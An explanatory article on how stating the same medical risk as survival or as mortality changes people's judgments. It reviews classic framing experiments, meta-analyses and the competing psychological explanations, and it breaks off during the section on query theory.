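# Survival and mortality framing of identical probabilities

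## What does it mean to state one risk as survival or as mortality?

A speaker can describe any risk with two possible outcomes by giving the chance of either one. If 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation and the other 10 die, a surgeon can tell the next patient that the chance of surviving is 90% or that the chance of dying is 10%. A frame is wording that gives the chance of only one outcome and leaves the listener to work out the other. The surgeon's first wording is a survival frame, and the second is a mortality frame.

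Since the early 1980s, psychologists have found that people often judge and choose differently depending on whether a risk is stated as survival or as mortality, even though the facts are the same. Economists, philosophers and linguists have joined the debate about what this finding means. The finding is also relevant to AI systems, which now state probabilities to people who ask about an illness or a treatment.

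### One probability, two wordings

Every patient either survives or dies, so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1. Subtracting either probability from 1 gives the other. For example, a 0.9 probability of survival means a 0.1 probability of death.

A survival figure and a mortality figure state the same risk only if they cover the same patients over the same period. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review, repeats an example in which both figures refer to the month after surgery. If some patients died later in the year, a surgeon could truthfully say that 90% survive the first month and that 15% die within twelve months, but those figures would describe two different risks.

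The standard theory of rational choice under risk, expected utility theory, gives the operation the same value under both wordings. The theory has a person assign each outcome a number, its utility, for how good that outcome is. The person then multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome and adds up the results. With living at 1 and dying at 0, the sums are:

- Survival frame: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
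- Mortality frame: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Only the order of the terms differs, whatever utilities are used. Suppose the alternative to the operation is a drug treatment that 85 of 100 patients survive. A patient who cares only about staying alive compares 0.9 with 0.85 and should choose the operation. A patient who expects lasting pain after surgery might assign life with that pain a utility of 0.8. The operation is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the drug is the better choice. Under the theory, the two patients can choose differently, but neither can prefer the operation on hearing "90% survive" and the drug on hearing "10% die", unless the wording has also changed what the patient believes about the operation.

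### Description invariance

The principle behind this result is description invariance, which holds that equivalent descriptions of an option should lead to the same preference. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, counts it among the four main assumptions of expected utility theory. Theorists have given up some of the others when people's behaviour did not fit them. Several dropped transitivity, for instance, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Invariance seemed too basic to give up, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that theorists mostly assume it without stating it as an axiom. A model that represents the operation as "life with probability 0.9, death with probability 0.1" cannot represent how the surgeon worded the risk.

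Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways people could satisfy the principle. People could translate every description into one standard form, for example by turning all mortality figures into survival figures before comparing treatments. Or they could value prospects in strict proportion to the probabilities and amounts involved, which would make the translation unnecessary. Human vision routinely does something like this translation, so a white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. People do not seem to spontaneously translate the options they choose between into a standard form.

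Psychologists define a framing effect as a difference in judgment or choice caused by the frame alone. This definition depends on the two descriptions being equivalent, but Sher and McKenzie note in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that researchers often leave "equivalent" undefined. Those who define it usually mean logical equivalence, in which each statement is true if and only if the other is. "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" are equivalent in this sense. Sher and McKenzie doubt that this is the right test, because a listener may learn something more from the speaker's choice of wording (they call this information leakage). If so, a patient could respond differently to two logically equivalent sentences without making a mistake.

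### The 600-person disease problem

The best-known demonstration of a framing effect involves a disease outbreak rather than an operation. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programs A and B, while another group of 155 read the same story and chose between C and D.

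| Program | Wording | Expected survivors | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 200 | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will | 200 | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 200 | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that all 600 will | 200 | 78% |

With 600 people at risk, programs A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. Yet support for the sure program fell from 72% to 22% when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths.

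All four programs have the same expected number of survivors (one third of 600 is 200), but nobody has to be indifferent between them. Gaines (2025) writes in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that "risk aversion is a taste, not an error." For example, someone might value each further life saved a little less than the one before and score an outcome by the square root of the number of survivors. Program A then scores about 14.1 and program B about 8.2, so this person takes the sure option. But program C also leaves 200 people alive and scores 14.1, and program D scores 8.2. A cautious person should therefore pick A and C, and a bold one B and D, but the majorities picked A and D.

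Each student saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between the groups, not within any one student's answers. We can infer from it that many of the students would have answered differently if they had received the other wording.

"200 people will be saved" mentions only the survivors, and "400 people will die" mentions only the dead, whereas each gamble states both of its possible results. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports a test of how much this mismatch matters. The researchers combined 18 option descriptions into 81 variants of the framing comparison and gave them to samples of 906 and 521 people. Much of the variation in risk preferences depended on whether a description contained positive information, negative information or both. A considerable framing effect remained in the balanced design, however, so the mismatch explains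 only part of the original result.

### Attribute, risky-choice and goal framing

The operation and the disease problem are examples of different kinds of framing, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to apply the research. The usual classification comes from Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998). *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* argues that studies of positive and negative wording had produced mixed results because researchers used the word "framing" for several different procedures.

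In attribute framing, the speaker describes one feature of one option positively or negatively, and the researcher measures how people evaluate that option. Examples are the operation and ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". In risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as gains or as losses, and the researcher measures their willingness to take a risk. In goal framing, a message recommends an action, and the researcher measures how persuasive it is. *The impact of age on goal-framing for health messages* gives a pair of such messages: people who exercise will gain years of healthy life, and people who do not exercise will lose them. A surgeon could use goal framing to urge the operation by saying "if you have it, you gain a good chance of living" or "if you refuse it, you lose that chance". Unlike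 the 90% and the 10%, these sentences describe the results of two different decisions.

(In political science and media research "framing" often means something broader still, namely stressing one aspect of an issue over another. Assistance to the poor can appear as a humanitarian act or as a matter of government spending. Those are different considerations, so description invariance does not apply to them.)

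The direction of a framing effect can depend on the kind of framing. In the disease problem, positive wording made people more cautious, and they chose 200 certain survivors over the gamble. This does not mean that a survival frame will make patients more cautious about surgery, because attribute framing usually has the opposite effect. Sher and McKenzie summarise experiments in which people were more willing to accept a treatment with "an 80% survival rate" than one with "a 20% mortality rate" over five years. Positive wording makes the thing it describes look better, so when it describes a risky operation, more people accept the risk. Some studies do not fit clearly into either category, including the lung cancer experiment of McNeil and colleagues (1982), which gave respondents a choice between two treatments.

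The explanations do not transfer easily either. Prospect theory, the leading account of the disease problem, assumes that people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and uses this to predict when they will gamble. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that this prediction requires options that differ in risk. People rating a packet of beef have no gamble to accept or refuse, but the label still changes their ratings.

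A person's response to one kind of framing is also of little use in predicting their response to the others. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), in *A New Look at Framing Effects*, had 102 people complete all three kinds of task under both frames, in two sessions a week apart. They found reliable effects for attribute framing and risky-choice framing but not for goal framing, and no significant interdependencies between the three. A sample of 102 could miss a weak connection but should have revealed a strong one. Kühberger finds strong and consistent evidence for risky-choice framing, a smaller and mostly positive literature on attribute framing, and no consistent evidence for goal framing. The most famous experiment in the field tested risky-choice framing, so it is not the best guide to how patients respond when a surgeon tells them they have a 90% chance of survival.

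Risky-choice framing and attribute framing may still be more alike than they seem. Kühberger describes an experiment in which people judged the sure option and the gamble separately. The frame changed their view of the sure option but had little effect on their view of the gamble. If that holds generally, risky-choice framing could be a special case of attribute framing, in which the frame makes the sure option look better or worse. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, reaches a similar point by considering individuals. If chance determines who survives, each of the 600 people has a one-in-three chance of living under every program. No option is sure for that person, and the risk can be stated as 33% survival or 67% mortality, just as a surgeon might state it. The programs still differ in the total number saved, because program A saves exactly 200 people and program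 B saves everybody or nobody. A government choosing between programs has reason to care about that difference, though a patient asking about their own chances may not.

### Calibration and value judgments

Two further terms help to separate what makes a stated probability accurate from what makes one wording preferable to another.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A surgeon who tells 1,000 patients they each have a 90% chance of survival is well calibrated if about 900 of them live. The other 100 or so die, so the surgeon would be equally well calibrated if they had told each patient the chance of death was 10%.

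A value judgment concerns what matters or which outcome is worse, and facts and logic alone do not settle it. The patient who rated life with lasting pain at 0.8 made such a judgment, and no survival statistic could show that the right number was 0.7. People have long disputed whether value judgments belong in scientific reporting. Defenders of the value-free ideal would keep them out, while critics point to inductive risk, the harm that may follow from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

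Better data would make the surgeon's 90% survival figure and 10% mortality figure more reliable by the same amount. As Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Psychology of Framing*, every message has to take one form and not another. This applies to the surgeon and to an AI system that answers the patient's question at home the evening before. Suppose this patient would agree to the operation after hearing the survival figure and decline it after hearing the mortality figure. Both figures are true and calibrated, so what determines which one the patient hears, and who makes that choice?

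## How much does the wording change people's choices?

Researchers usually measure how often the frame alone changes a medical choice by giving the two wordings to two similar groups and comparing their answers. The best-known experiment of this kind uses the same figures as the surgeon, 90% and 10%.

### The lung cancer experiment

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 1,153 people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. The respondents were 238 outpatients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Tversky and Kahneman reprint the figures, which describe 100 patients having each treatment:

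| Time | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Respondents in the survival frame read only the numbers alive, and those in the mortality frame read only the numbers dead.

Surgery is more dangerous at first, because 10 patients die during the operation or soon after it, while nobody dies during radiation. By five years, however, 34 surgery patients are alive, compared with 22 radiation patients. Neither treatment is plainly better. If deaths occur evenly between the dates in the table, the two groups have equal numbers of survivors a little under three years after treatment, and the average patient in either group lives for 2.8 or 2.9 of the first five years. Surgery's advantage is that more patients live beyond five years. A patient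 might reasonably choose radiation to improve the chance of living through the coming year, or surgery to improve the chance of living long enough to raise small children.

Most respondents chose surgery in both frames, but the majority was smaller among those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman report that the share choosing radiation rose from 18% in the survival frame to 44% in the mortality frame. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, give a smaller difference for the same experiment. Tversky and Kahneman's figures cover only 553 of the 1,153 respondents, so the two differences probably come from different parts of the sample. *Puzzle*, an article on Statistics.com, gives the largest difference, for the physicians alone, whom it calls surgeons.

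| Account | Chose surgery, survival frame | Chose surgery, mortality frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 82% | 56% | 26 points |
| Macchi and Zulato | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| *Puzzle* (physicians) | 84% | 50% | 34 points |

These are net differences. If a few people respond to the frame in the opposite direction, the number whose choice depends on the wording is larger than the gap between the groups.

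Besides the frame, the researchers varied whether respondents were told which treatment was surgery and which was radiation. They also used two kinds of data, cumulative probabilities (the share of patients who had lived or died by each date) and life expectancy. Patients, students and physicians all found surgery relatively more attractive when the treatments were named, and also when the data consisted of life expectancy. Respondents who saw the names presumably drew on opinions they already held about the two treatments. Life expectancy is an average over all patients and does not show when deaths happen, so it hides radiation's main attraction, which is that nobody dies at the start.

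Giving life expectancy instead of a table of dates also shifted people towards surgery, although it doesn't sound like persuasion. A doctor who considers only whether to say "survive" or "die" would therefore miss part of the problem.

### Why the immediate risk matters

Tversky and Kahneman use the first row of the table to explain the result. Radiation removes the immediate risk of death, and this advantage looks bigger as a fall in mortality from 10% to 0% than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%, though both describe the same ten patients.

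The one-year and five-year figures may add to the effect if people compare the treatments by ratio. At one year, surgery has 39% more deaths than radiation but only 12% fewer survivors. At five years, it has 55% more survivors but only 15% fewer deaths. Reading about deaths would then make radiation's early advantage look larger and surgery's later advantage look smaller, and reading about survivors would do the opposite. The frame could therefore change how much weight people give to the near and distant future, without changing how good surgery sounds in general.

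McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to risking immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival data, radiotherapy appeared to be the better choice for several of the patients. Mortality figures draw attention to a risk that matters to such patients, so we can't assume that choices in the survival frame are sensible and those in the mortality frame are distorted by fear.

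The experiment is not a pure test of attribute framing, which concerns one feature of one option. Respondents compared two treatments at three points in time, and the frame could affect any of the six figures or the trade-off between them. The experiment also differs from the 600-person disease problem because neither treatment has a sure outcome. Radiation is the "safe" option only during the treatment itself, and 78 of its 100 patients die within five years.

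Some researchers nevertheless class surgery as the risky option. They have called the result a "reverse pattern" because positive wording led more people to take the risk, whereas in the disease problem it led fewer people to do so. The name is a little misleading, since attribute framing usually has this effect.

### Did people misread the deaths?

Macchi and Zulato suggest instead that the reverse pattern may have arisen because many people misread the mortality figures. Of 100 surgery patients, 10 die during surgery, 32 have died by one year and 66 have died by five years. Each total includes the earlier deaths, but people normally expect a new number to bring new information, so they may add the three together and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, which makes it look like the better treatment even in the long run. The survival figures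 do not encourage this mistake, because the 68 patients alive at one year must be among the 90 who survived surgery.

The researchers first repeated the original problem with 150 students in Milan. In the survival frame, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% in the mortality frame, a far larger difference than in 1982. Several students complained that the numbers in the mortality version were wrong. One worked through the addition and still preferred radiation.

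A second experiment compared this text with a version that prevents the mistake. In the new mortality frame, 10 patients die during surgery, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. Each of the four texts went to 45 students:

| Text | Chose surgery, survival frame | Chose surgery, mortality frame |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with running totals | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| Revised, with new deaths at each date | 73.3% | 71.1% |

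The framing effect almost vanished with the revised text, but the groups were so small that the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 20 points. The experiment is good evidence against an effect of 42 or even 26 points, but it doesn't rule out the 17 points in Macchi and Zulato's own account of the 1982 results.

In a third experiment, 430 people read a mortality version only. Surgery was chosen by 17.0% of those who saw running totals, 68.5% of those who saw the new deaths at each date, and 59.1% of those who saw the deaths in each interval ("between treatment and 1 year"). When asked whether the numbers were correct, 51.8% of the people who saw running totals said they were not, compared with about 11% in the other two groups. The reasons people gave fit the same explanation. Of the 117 people who saw running totals and chose radiation, 53 wrongly said that it was better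 in the long term.

So misreading can produce a very large difference between the frames, but it probably explains less of the original result than of the Milan one. In the 1982 mortality frame, a majority of respondents (56% or 58%) still chose surgery, which would be hard to explain if most of them had believed that surgery killed more people in the long run. In Milan, no more than 22% of participants chose surgery when they saw running totals of deaths.

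Earlier replications do not settle the question. According to Macchi and Zulato, a published study by Almashat and colleagues (2008) and unpublished theses by Tengs (1987) and Stoner (2007) reproduced the effect with running totals. Stoner (2007), in *The Effects of Framing on Decision Making*, gave the lung cancer scenario to 108 adults over 60, some deciding alone and some with others. With intervals, which should prevent the misreading, Almashat and colleagues still found a framing effect among 54 people, but Tengs found none in two experiments with 123 and 68 people. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports that participants were less inclined to choose surgery when they saw mortality figures alone than when they saw survival figures or both, which is the usual direction of the effect.

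Anyone who gives a patient figures for several dates can avoid the problem by stating the additional deaths since the previous date ("22 more") instead of the running total ("32"). This change is separate from survival or mortality framing, yet in Milan it changed more people's choices than the framing did in 1982.

### One treatment and one probability

Experiments with one option and one probability also find framing effects. They are a better guide to what happens when a surgeon says only "90% survive" or "10% die", because the patient then hears a single number and has nothing to add up.

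Jasper and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of framing on teratogenic risk perception in pregnant women*, studied how women judged the danger of a safe drug to a fetus. Half of the women read that there was a 1–3% chance of having a malformed child, and the other half that there was a 97–99% chance of having a normal child. The first group then put the risk at 14.9% on average and the second at 8.3%, and the first group was less likely to want the drug. The evidence for the difference in perceived risk is thin (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). More notably, both groups put the risk far above the 3% maximum implied by the figures they had just read, and even the second group's average was almost three times that maximum.

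O&G Magazine's *How to communicate risk* describes a trial with patients who were considering angioplasty, a procedure that opens narrowed arteries. Some watched a short video in which 99% of patients had no major complications, and others watched a video in which one patient in 100 had a complication. The article uses the trial to illustrate that presentation can significantly affect decisions. However, if the article describes the videos accurately, they were not quite equivalent. Only the first specified "major" complications, so a patient could reasonably find it more reassuring.

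The most detailed recent evidence comes from *The effect of attribute framing on beliefs and attitudes* (2025), which reports two online experiments on allergy tablets with 750 American adults in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction. Each participant saw one medicine, either a well-known brand or a cheaper generic version. Participants read either that 74 of 100 people had milder symptoms after taking it or that 26 of 100 had no reduction in symptoms.

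In the first experiment, people who read the positive text rated the medicine 8.13 out of 10 on average, and those who read the negative text rated it 6.10. The gap was larger for their belief that the medicine would work (7.16 against 4.74). The second experiment used other medicines and a combined scale, and the positive text again led to higher ratings (7.70 against 6.19). In both experiments, people who read the positive text were also more certain of their opinions. The brand mattered much less than the frame, with branded tablets averaging 7.31 and generic ones 6.91 in the first experiment. The researchers had expected the frame to have the most influence on the less familiar generic medicines, but neither experiment supported this.

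In a check at the end, 93% of participants in the first experiment and 86% in the second picked out the right percentage, so forgetting or inattention does not explain these results. But the experiments gave people very little other information, and a failed allergy tablet is much less serious than a death during surgery. Participants also rated the medicines rather than choosing whether to take them. A patient with no better alternative can rate a medicine two points lower and still take it.

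*Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* includes a one-option task and a choice between treatments. Participants rated a medicine more favourably when they read how many of 100 patients had improved than when they read how many had not. They were also more willing to choose the riskier of two treatments when they saw survival rates. Both effects were statistically significant, though the second only modestly (p = 0.039).

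The allergy paper also describes an older experiment, by Wilson and colleagues (1987), with much worse odds than in the surgeon's case. More people were willing to have an operation when it was described as having a 10% probability of survival than when it was described as having a 90% probability of death. If that account is right, the positive wording makes people more willing to have an operation even when survival is unlikely.

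### When the mortality frame favours a treatment

A mortality frame can make a treatment more attractive when people compare it with another treatment.

In a mail survey, 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients read about a hypothetical trial of an old drug and a new one. Some learned that 94% of patients survived on the old drug and 96% on the new one. Others learned that 6% died on the old drug and 4% on the new one. The new drug had more side effects. These were the shares who rated it as more effective:

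| Wording | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| "Reduces mortality by a third" | 93.8% | 89.3% |

Here the mortality frame increased preference for the new drug by about 15 points. A drop from 6 deaths to 4 looks substantial, while a rise from 94 survivors to 96 looks trivial. The same effect applies to the immediate risk in the lung cancer problem, where radiation had fewer deaths and so gained from the mortality frame.

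Another survey asked physicians about removing a cancer patient's healthy breast as a precaution. When the question described an increase in mortality, 63.7% recommended the operation, compared with 45.8% when it described an equal decrease in survival. Here the deaths were a risk of not operating, so mentioning them made the surgery more attractive.

A mortality frame could make the surgeon's operation more appealing for the same reason. If the alternative is a drug treatment that 85 of 100 patients survive, the operation cuts deaths by a third, from 15 to 10, but raises survival by only about 6%, from 85 to 90. The figure "10% die" may alarm a patient who considers the operation alone but persuade one who compares it with the drug. Predicting which frame will encourage surgery requires knowing what the patient is comparing it with.

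The last row of the table shows that describing the benefit as a one-third reduction in mortality had a larger effect than the choice between survival and mortality wording. It moved the doctors a further 25 points and the patients a further 22. This description is not equivalent to the others, because it omits how many people die in the first place. A drug that saves 2 patients in 10,000 could also reduce mortality by a third.

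### Weak, missing and reversed effects

In some experiments, the frame matters only under certain conditions. *The language of uncertainty in genetic risk communication* (2001) reports an experiment in which 300 medical students considered a decision about prenatal testing for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease. The students received the probability in either numbers or words, and the outcome was described as having a child either with or without the disease. The frame significantly affected the choices of students who received words, but those who received numbers chose much the same under either frame.

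This is one of the few direct comparisons of words and numbers in this literature, and it suggests that framing has less effect when people see a precise figure. The effect may also be missing because most of the students favoured testing whatever they read, so the frame had few undecided people to influence. But framing still affected the women who read about the safe drug and the people who rated allergy tablets, even though both groups saw numbers.

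The effect of the wording can also depend on who the patients are. *Human decision-making in medicine* studied physicians' choices in a scenario where the patients either had haemophilia or used intravenous drugs. The physicians showed the typical framing effect when choosing a treatment for the haemophilia patients, but no effect when choosing for the drug users. In the survival frame, the share choosing the risky treatment differed significantly between the two groups of patients. The effect of the wording seems to have depended on the physicians' attitudes to the patients.

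The disease problem also has exceptions. According to the text of *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, participants took more risks in the positive frame of that problem than in the negative one (p = 0.007), the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981. This may be a real reversal or a mistake in writing up the result. Because other researchers have often reproduced the original pattern, a mistake seems at least as likely.

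These exceptions have little in common. In the prenatal testing study, most people already had a clear preference. In the physician study, the effect depended on the patient, and in the Milan study, it depended on how the deaths were counted. It is therefore unsafe to apply the percentage from one experiment to another decision.

### Pooled estimates

Reviews that combine many studies give a better idea of the effect's typical size than a single study does, provided the studies resemble the decision in question.

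*Describing treatment effects to patients* (Moxey and colleagues, 2003) gives the most relevant estimate for surgery. It reviews 40 experiments, 24 of them on treatments, five on immunisation and 11 on health behaviour. People were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery to other treatments when they saw survival figures as when they saw mortality figures (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). At that ratio, if half of patients would choose surgery in the mortality frame, about three quarters would choose it in the survival frame. The original lung cancer experiment gives a ratio of about 1.3 on the lowest figures above and 1.7 for the physicians, so it is not an outlier.

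A 2019 review of attribute framing by Barnes and colleagues, cited in the allergy paper, found an average effect equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between groups, which researchers would call small to medium. The effect on attitudes in the first allergy experiment was about four times as large. That experiment is therefore best read as showing how strong attribute framing can be when people have almost no other information.

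*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In studies that gave each frame to a different group, the average difference was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). But the published studies showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers to leave weak ones unpublished. An unusually large number of studies had results just strong enough to be statistically significant. The researchers estimated that 93 weak results were missing, and adding hypothetical results to replace them gave a corrected effect of 0.22.

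If half of the people in one frame choose an option, an effect of 0.50 means that about 69% choose it in the other frame, and an effect of 0.22 means that about 59% do. The correction is a guess about studies that nobody has seen, so the true figure could be higher or lower. It is still a reason to be cautious about other averages of published work, including the ratio of 1.51 for surgery.

The moral judgment estimate is weak evidence about how wording affects patients' choices about their own operations, however. McDonald and colleagues excluded decisions that affected only the person making them, but included medical decisions made for somebody else. Most of their results came from the disease problem or close variants of it. They also counted an effect as positive when it matched the pattern in that problem, where people are more cautious in the positive frame and take more risks in the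 negative one. If the survival frame made more people choose risky surgery for a relative, that effect would count as negative and lower the average.

Their comparisons between types of study still make it less likely that framing affects only undergraduates in laboratories. Students responded much like other people, and online experiments gave almost the same average effect as experiments in person. The effect was about as large when no lives were at stake (0.43) as when lives were (0.51), and the difference was not statistically significant. However, results varied between studies much more than chance would produce.

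### Training and numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. A numerate patient can easily work out that 10% mortality means 90% survival, so one might expect framing to mainly affect people who find this difficult.

Experiments have not shown that training in medicine or statistics reduces the framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman report that the lung cancer effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among patients. In the mail survey about the two drugs, none of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant. Macchi and Zulato divided their first sample equally between students of statistics, medicine and other subjects, and found a significant framing effect in each group of 50. The effect was numerically largest among the statistics students, but the groups were too small to establish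 a ranking.

Training is only a rough indicator of numeracy, and some patients are better with numbers than some physicians. These comparisons could therefore miss a difference that a numeracy test would reveal. But they do show that a medical degree or a statistics course is not enough to remove the effect.

People probably face two separate difficulties, understanding the figures and thinking of the figure that isn't stated. The Milan experiments show that clearer wording can help a great deal with the first. A statistician who reads "10 will die" knows that 90 will live, but has no particular reason to think of this before choosing. Numeracy should therefore help more with the first difficulty than with the second.

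### Imagined and real decisions

Nearly all of these results come from people who had nothing at stake. The patients, students and physicians in the lung cancer experiment imagined having cancer, and so did the participants in Milan. The doctors and patients in the mail survey judged an invented trial, and the allergy participants rated tablets on a screen. The disease problem, which dominates the research on moral judgments, is also hypothetical.

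Some studies come closer than others to a real decision. Among the experiments here, the angioplasty trial most resembles a conversation before an operation, because its patients were considering the procedure. The drug study asked women about a risk in pregnancy, but it measured their beliefs and intentions, not what they took. The 1978 interviews with people who had operable lung cancer are good evidence that such patients fear immediate death, but the interviews did not compare two frames.

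Experiments with imagined choices could overstate or understate the effect. A real patient usually has days to think, has talked to family, and can ask the surgeon how many people die. This gives the patient information that the experiment withheld, which should weaken the influence of a single sentence. But a frightened patient may fix on the word "die" when a healthy student filling in a questionnaire would not. Macchi and Zulato acknowledge that their scenario is far from clinical reality and suggest adding quality of life, combinations of treatments and a fuller description of the illness.

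A patient who types "how risky is my operation?" the evening before surgery and reads a one-sentence reply is in some respects closer to the participants in the experiments than to a patient in a consultation. They may see only one figure, with no comparison to another treatment, and have nobody in the room to ask.

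## Why do equivalent statements lead to different choices, and is that irrational?

Psychologists have several explanations for why patients respond differently to "90% survive" and "10% die". In some, the patient mishandles the information, but in others the patient picks up on a difference between the two sentences, and responding to the frame may then be sensible.

### Good words and bad words

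The simplest explanation is that "survive" has pleasant associations and "die" has unpleasant ones. Each word brings related thoughts to mind, such as going home or a funeral, and the feelings attached to them affect how the patient judges the operation. In *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*, Kreiner and Gamliel contrast this account with one based on attention, in which the patient concentrates on the 90 survivors and neglects the 10 deaths.

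If associations alone caused the effect, it should depend on the word used and not on how much the listener knows about the subject. This fits well with a result from the previous section, where positive wording made people more willing to have an operation even when the chance of survival was only 10%.

A study of basketball doesn't fit this explanation well. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Leong and others (2017) in which people judged a player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. The wording had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball. Those people responded to the framing of a medical treatment as strongly as everyone else did, so they were not immune to framing in general. "Missed" presumably sounds as bad to them as to anybody else, but they already know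 how often players usually miss.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

Prospect theory puts the difference in what the patient compares the outcome with. "90% survive" encourages the patient to start from death and see survival as a gain, while "10% die" encourages the patient to start from life and see death as a loss. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Suppose, for illustration, that living counts as a gain of 1 and dying as a loss of 2:

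- Survival frame: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Mortality frame: 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2

Judged alone, the operation looks like an opportunity in one frame and a threat in the other. The drug treatment that 85 of 100 patients survive would score 0.85 and −0.3. The operation beats it in both frames, but by 0.05 in the survival frame and 0.10 in the mortality frame. This matches the mail survey about two drugs, where more people recognised the better drug when they read about deaths. (The full theory also gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so a 10% chance of death would count for more than 10%.)

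However, the extra weight of losses cannot explain the reversal in the 600-person disease problem. Doubling the weight of losses makes programs C and D both twice as bad, so their order stays the same. In prospect theory, the reversal occurs because each further life gained or lost matters less than the one before. Scoring survivors by their square root gave the sure program 14.1 and the gamble 8.2. If people score deaths the same way, the sure loss of 400 lives comes to −20 and the gamble to −16.3, so the gamble now looks better.

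Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, explain how to test this. An outcome in which nothing is gained or lost has a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the score of a gamble. If the description leaves out the chance that "nobody" will be saved, or that "nobody" will die, choices should stay the same. Kühberger and Tanner (2010) tried this with 558 people and four environmental problems. These were the shares who chose the gamble:

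| Description of the gamble | Positive frame | Negative frame |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 61% |
| Without the "nobody" (or "none") part | 52% | 48% |
| With only the "nobody" (or "none") part | 23% | 78% |

Choices changed when the description left out the part that should have been worth nothing, and the framing effect disappeared. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the main findings with 1,119 Chinese participants, and again in two further studies that varied the gamble's probability or made one option better on average. Prospect theory does not explain this pattern, though it may still describe how people feel about gains and losses.

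### Keeping the gist

Fuzzy-trace theory explains the different choices by proposing that people choose based on the simplest meaning that separates the options, and use finer detail only when that fails. The simplest distinction is between some and none, and the next is between more and less. In the positive frame of the disease problem, the sure program means "some people will be saved" and the gamble means "some people will be saved or nobody will", so the sure program looks better. In the negative frame, the sure program means "some people will die" and the gamble means "some people will die or nobody will", so the gamble looks better. If the gamble's description omits the "nobody" outcome, both options have the same gist and people have little reason to prefer either.

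A patient who hears "10% die" would similarly be left with "some people die from this". The theory may also explain why radiation gained so much from the mortality frame in the lung cancer experiment. During treatment, some surgery patients die (10 in 100) and no radiation patients do. In the survival frame, 90 surgery patients and 100 radiation patients live, so "some survive" describes both treatments and the patient needs a finer comparison. A drug with 15 deaths in 100 would not have radiation's advantage, because some patients would die with either the drug or surgery.

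A patient can remember "26 of 100" and still judge the tablet by the thought that it fails for some people. Most participants in the allergy experiments picked out the right percentage afterwards.

Gist does not account for the whole effect either. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou scored an option's description +1 if it mentioned only the good outcome, −1 if only the bad one, and 0 if both. They expected people to favour the gamble more as its score rose relative to the sure option's. In the original disease problem, the gamble always scores 0. The sure program scores +1 in the positive frame, which should favour the sure program, and −1 in the negative frame, which should favour the gamble.

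When the researchers described both options completely in both frames, the framing effect was about half its usual size. It was statistically significant in the larger of their two original samples and in a later sample of 1,697 people matched to the US census, but not among the 521 students. No version of fuzzy-trace theory or of their own model fully explained the remaining effect. DeKay (2026) again found a framing effect when both options were fully described, in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*.

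All of these experiments tested risky choices, in which people compare a sure option with a gamble. A patient who hears about one operation has no sure option to compare, so the experiments do not show that half the effect of "90% survive" comes from leaving out the 10%.

### Which reasons come to mind first

According to query theory, framing affects choices by changing the order in which people think of reasons. A patient deciding about surgery considers the reasons for it and the reasons against it one after the other, usually without noticing. The frame affects which reasons come first, and recalling those makes the others harder to recall. A patient who hears "90% survive" starts with the reasons for surgery and ends up with more of them, while a patient who hears "10% die" starts with the reasons against.

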